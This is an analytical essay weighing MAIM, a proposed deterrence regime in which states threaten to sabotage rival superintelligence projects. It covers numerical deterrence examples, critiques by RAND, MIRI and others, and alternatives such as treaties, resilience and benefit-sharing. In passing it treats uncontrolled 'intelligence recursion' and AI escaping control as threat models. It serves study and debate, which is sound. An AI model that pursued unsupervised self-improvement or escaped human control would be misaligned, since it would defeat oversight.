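The range of prizes at which the threat works depends on how effective sabotage is and how much A would lose from retaliation. If sabotage cut B's chance of success to 0.05, the threat would work for prizes between about 2 and 80. If sabotage were sure to end the project, no prize would be large enough to make B try. But if sabotage were as weak as in the table and A lost 3 from retaliation instead of 1, A would carry out the sabotage only for prizes above 15. B would race for prizes that large even if it expected sabotage, so the threat would fail at every size of prize.

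Deterrence also requires both sides to roughly agree on how large the prize is. Suppose B thinks it is racing for a commercial prize worth 4, while A believes the prize is worth 10. B expects no sabotage and goes ahead, but A attacks. If B had known what A believed, it would have stopped.

### Is a delay enough to deter?

Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr of RAND doubt that the threat of sabotage would change a determined racer's mind. Hendrycks and Khoja quote them as arguing that halting a program leaves a state about as badly off as having a rival wreck it, since the program is gone either way. The objection is right if obeying means giving up a great deal. Suppose that B's ordinary AI industry is worth 5, and that B has to close it to satisfy A. B then loses 5 by obeying and at most 4 by racing, so it will race for any prize, however small.

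Hendrycks and Khoja's best answer is to narrow the demand. The threat would apply only to an "intelligence recursion", in which a huge number of AI systems design the next generation with little human involvement. B could keep its chatbots, medical research and commercial income as long as it did not hand AI research over to machines. It would then give up little by complying, so the threat could deter it.

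They also argue that MAIM is useful even against a rival determined to race whatever the consequences, because the rival would have to spend heavily on hardening, would have a reason to avoid the riskiest methods, and would reveal its intentions by carrying on. The last two points are sound, but hardening can help the rival more than it hurts. Suppose the prize is 8 and A's threat of attack would deter an unprotected B. If B spends 2 on protection that keeps its chance of success at 0.4 after an attack, A would gain only 0.8 from an attack that costs it 1. A therefore doesn't attack, and B races undisturbed.

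David Abecassis doubts that sabotage would do more than slow a project. His essay *Refining MAIM* (2025) comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that wants to prevent the early creation of superintelligence. Engineers track training runs closely, so they would probably notice interference and restore an earlier copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11 percent of the machines it could have reached. AI hardware is more varied than those centrifuges and belongs to many owners, who could stop an attack from spreading by turning off the power. In tabletop games about AI, players representing the United States and China often sabotaged each other in secret, and both programs slowed. Abecassis had not seen a game in which sabotage, or even open strikes, stopped AI development.

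If delay is too weak a threat against a prize like world dominance, the saboteur has to threaten something worse, such as attacks on targets outside AI. Abecassis points out that this shifts deterrence from threatening to make a project fail to threatening to punish a country for trying. Threats of punishment are usually less stable because punishment is more likely to lead to a wider war.

The games cannot show how real governments would behave, and a few months' delay may matter more than the players assumed when a rival is only a few months behind. Repeated delays also add up. In the numerical example, if A could strike twice with the same effect each time, B would need a prize of about 39, rather than 13, to keep going. Hendrycks and Khoja's ladder of repeated, growing attacks therefore deters more than a single raid. Their comparison with the American campaign against Iran's nuclear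 program is less helpful. It shows that states will sabotage a program they fear, but Iran kept enriching uranium through years of sabotage.

The "Jackpot Jinx" argument, which appeared within days of the proposal, considers a prize with no upper bound. Nuclear war would bring only ruin, but superintelligence might bring anything from extinction to almost unlimited abundance. If the possible gain is unlimited, any chance of it outweighs any loss from sabotage, so a state always does better by racing. In the numerical example, this corresponds to the bottom row of the table, but with a prize so large that only certain failure could deter B.

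This argument predicts war at least as strongly as it predicts a race, because a state that stands to lose without limit would accept any retaliation to stop its rival. It also confuses the abundance that superintelligence might create with the gap between winning and losing, which drives both states. The two may differ greatly. If B's superintelligence made everyone rich, A would share in the gain and have little reason to sabotage the project.

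Leaders may also be too cautious to act on expected gains alone. In the bottom row of the table, B expects to gain 26 from racing but has a 70% chance of failing. Abecassis accepts that a government might refuse that bet because it is so likely to lose a huge investment or start a war. The same government might take the bet if it believed its rival was about to win, since doing nothing would then seem riskier.

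### Can the saboteur be deterred?

Wildeford and Delaney think the greatest weakness of deterrence by sabotage is that a rival can deter the sabotage too. In its 2018 nuclear posture review, the first Trump administration said the United States might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. A Chinese leader planning to wreck an American AI project might therefore prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war.

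Hendrycks and Khoja cite the same American threat as evidence that deterrence does not need precise red lines. They note that American generals have hinted at a nuclear response to severe cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and that no rival has taken down the power grid. But the example supports their critics at least as much, because if the threat has protected the grid, it may also protect data centers from sabotage, particularly those that share a power supply with a city.

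Another complaint is that MAIM lacks the features that made nuclear deterrence work. Wildeford and Delaney list seven, including certainty of retaliation and knowledge of who attacked. Hendrycks and Khoja have a better reply here, that MAIM does not depend on retaliation. The victim loses its project whether or not it knows who was responsible, so a developer has reason to fear sabotage from anyone. Secrecy also protects the saboteur from punishment, which in the numerical example would lower the smallest prize that makes sabotage worthwhile.

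Secrecy makes sabotage less effective as a warning, though. Hendrycks and Khoja want early acts of sabotage to signal that a line has been crossed, but an engineer who finds a burned-out transformer may assume it failed on its own. To make sure the victim understands the warning, the saboteur has to give up some of the secrecy that kept the attack safe.

### Who would know that a line had been crossed?

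A red line is useful only if a rival cannot reach superintelligence without crossing it and outsiders can see when the rival crosses it. Abecassis thinks outsiders could not see when a rival starts an intelligence recursion and would have little time to react. AI's share of AI research can grow without any clear jump, and Amodei dated its recent rise only to about the summer of 2026. A developer could therefore move toward a recursion in steps, each too small to justify an attack.

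Even developers cannot reliably predict what their next model will do, and further training or better software can add abilities after the main training run ends. A foreign government has to judge the same things through spies. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than MAIM's proponents acknowledge.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that most forecasts put the time from recursion to superintelligence at months to years, which is long enough to act. They add that vague limits can still restrain people, as with laws that require "reasonable" behavior. Delaney similarly notes that nobody has said exactly how a Russian aircraft would have to behave before a NATO country shot it down, but that Russia would probably be bolder if it knew no NATO country would ever shoot.

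Deterrence does not need an exact line. But radar can track an aircraft, and everyone notices a blackout, so the uncertainty in those cases is about how the other side will respond. With AI, it is also unclear whether anyone has crossed the line. A vague threat restrains a developer only if the developer believes its rival can detect a violation.

Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and Khoja say that the threat of sabotage would persuade states to accept them. Abecassis calls this circular, because a state cannot threaten to punish a violation it cannot detect. The state would first have to threaten something else, such as attacks on ordinary data centers, and the target would have good reason to resist such blackmail.

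Abecassis would draw the line earlier, at things outsiders can count, such as the most advanced chip factories or large concentrations of computing power. That line is easier to monitor than a later, narrower one, but much harder to obey, because a state would have to give up many useful systems as well as dangerous ones. This burden is the weakness that Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr identified. Abecassis accepts it because the aim is to prevent advanced AI development rather than to manage it.

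### Would the threat make a crisis worse?

Mazarr returned to the dispute in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* and argued that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War, because it depends on each side's readiness to strike first, whereas nuclear peace rested on the ability to retaliate. Each side would watch the other's laboratories with near paranoia, and a misread report could start a war.

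A further problem, which Mazarr raised earlier with Rehman and Mueller, is that a state that finishes its superintelligence before anyone attacks might be able to block every later attack. In terms of the preventive-attack condition, a rival's chance of success is good today but may fall to near zero after some date it cannot identify. This pushes the rival to act early, when the evidence is weakest.

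Hendrycks and Khoja answer that this danger comes from the race and would exist even if nobody had proposed MAIM. A state that feared a rival's superintelligence would spy on that rival, prepare sabotage and worry about acting too late. They argue that escalation ladders and agreed inspections can only improve on that. They are right about the motive, which comes from the prize, and right that starting with a small cyberattack leaves more room for talks than starting with missiles.

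An announced policy of sabotage still changes what each side expects. If Beijing had promised to attack any project that crossed a line, an American commander who saw a data center fail would be quicker to suspect China, even if the cause was faulty wiring. In Schelling's game of surprise attack, this suspicion raises each side's estimate of the chance that the other will attack. More sabotage also produces more incidents that nervous people could misread. MAIM may well be better than an unplanned, last-minute rush to attack, but that doesn't show it is better than a policy of making attacks harder.

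### Proposals that act on the prize or on the ease of attack

Other proposals can be compared with MAIM by what they would do to each cause of instability.

| Proposal | Effect on the prize | Effect on ease of attack |
|---|---|---|
| MAIM | Lowers the chance that anyone wins it | Keeps attack easy on purpose |
| Mazarr's Resilient Equilibrium | Shrinks it, if the two sides stay nearly level | Makes attack harder |
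| AGI Rideout | Shrinks its military part | Makes attack harder |
| Strikes on a Chinese AGI | None | Relies on attack being easy |
| A treaty to halt development | Removes it while the treaty holds | Little |
| Sharing the benefits | Shrinks it | None |

Mazarr's alternative, Resilient Equilibrium, has four parts. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI progress. Each would invest in intelligence about the other's programs and about AI accidents and misuse. The United States would keep investing in AI to avoid falling decisively behind. Above all, it would harden, hide and disperse its AI infrastructure and prepare the rest of society to keep functioning during disruption.

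Mazarr's plan assumes a smaller prize than MAIM does. He expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps and at different times in different fields, so no single moment would offer anyone lasting dominance. He also sees little sign that either government expects such a moment. If he is right, mutual restraint should be fairly easy, because neither side has much reason to attack. But he concedes that a single major threshold could change this, and resilience alone would then not remove the trailing side's motive to attack. The American promise to keep up may also reassure Beijing less than he hopes, because officials in Washington talk about winning.

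Frelinger and Mueller plan for leaders who do expect lasting dominance. Their AGI Rideout strategy would make the AI ecosystem more resilient and develop ways to counter an adversary's new AI-enabled forces, rather than try to win the race or slow it. These countermeasures affect the prize as well as the ease of attack. A state that can survive its rival's AI-designed weapons loses less by coming second, so it has less reason to strike or to race. But a country has to build these defenses before it knows which weapons it will face.

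In *Superpowers and AGI*, Jacob Stokes raised the option of strikes on a Chinese AGI project as a response to a surprise breakthrough that brought China to AGI first. The press gave this option more prominence than the report did. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, announced that it was time to consider bombing, whereas the CNAS report recommends an exercise in which officials would work through when and how to intervene. According to the French article *Un ancien responsable de l'administration Obama estime qu'il est temps d'envisager*, Stokes calls strikes the most dangerous option and the most likely to lead to war.

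Stokes's doubt that AGI would automatically bring dominance makes a strike hard to justify. If coming second means losing some influence and some markets, the United States would be risking nuclear war for a modest gain. A strike could make sense only if Washington had concluded that the system it was targeting would leave it helpless. An exercise held in advance might at least show officials how hard that would be to establish. But the exercise could also alarm Beijing, which might reasonably consider hiding its progress.

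Some of Abecassis's later work drops sabotage as the main tool. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes a treaty that would halt dangerous advances and leave today's safe uses of AI alone. Nobody could win the prize while the halt held. In 2023 Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, had already written in TIME that the parties to a treaty of this kind should be willing to destroy a rogue data center by airstrike. Such a strike would enforce a rule that many states had accepted, so the target could less easily mistake it for a bid for advantage, but it might still start a war.

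States are more likely to agree to a halt if they fear the technology itself. Root finds that cooperation to stop the spread of dangerous systems becomes possible when the game of mutual sabotage includes growing dangers that neither side can avoid, such as misuse or AI that escapes control.

Sharing the prize acts on the motive most directly, and Abecassis suggests combining it with threats. Sharing alone has a commitment problem, because nobody could force the winner to hand over the near-half share that Tan's model requires. The threat of sabotage could help enforce the promise. If A can still wreck B's data centers, B has something to lose by breaking its word, much like the collateral that would make a rising state's offer believable. The arrangement would be strongest while B was still building its system and weakest once B's AI could defend its own data centers, so A would need to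 receive a good part of its share before then.
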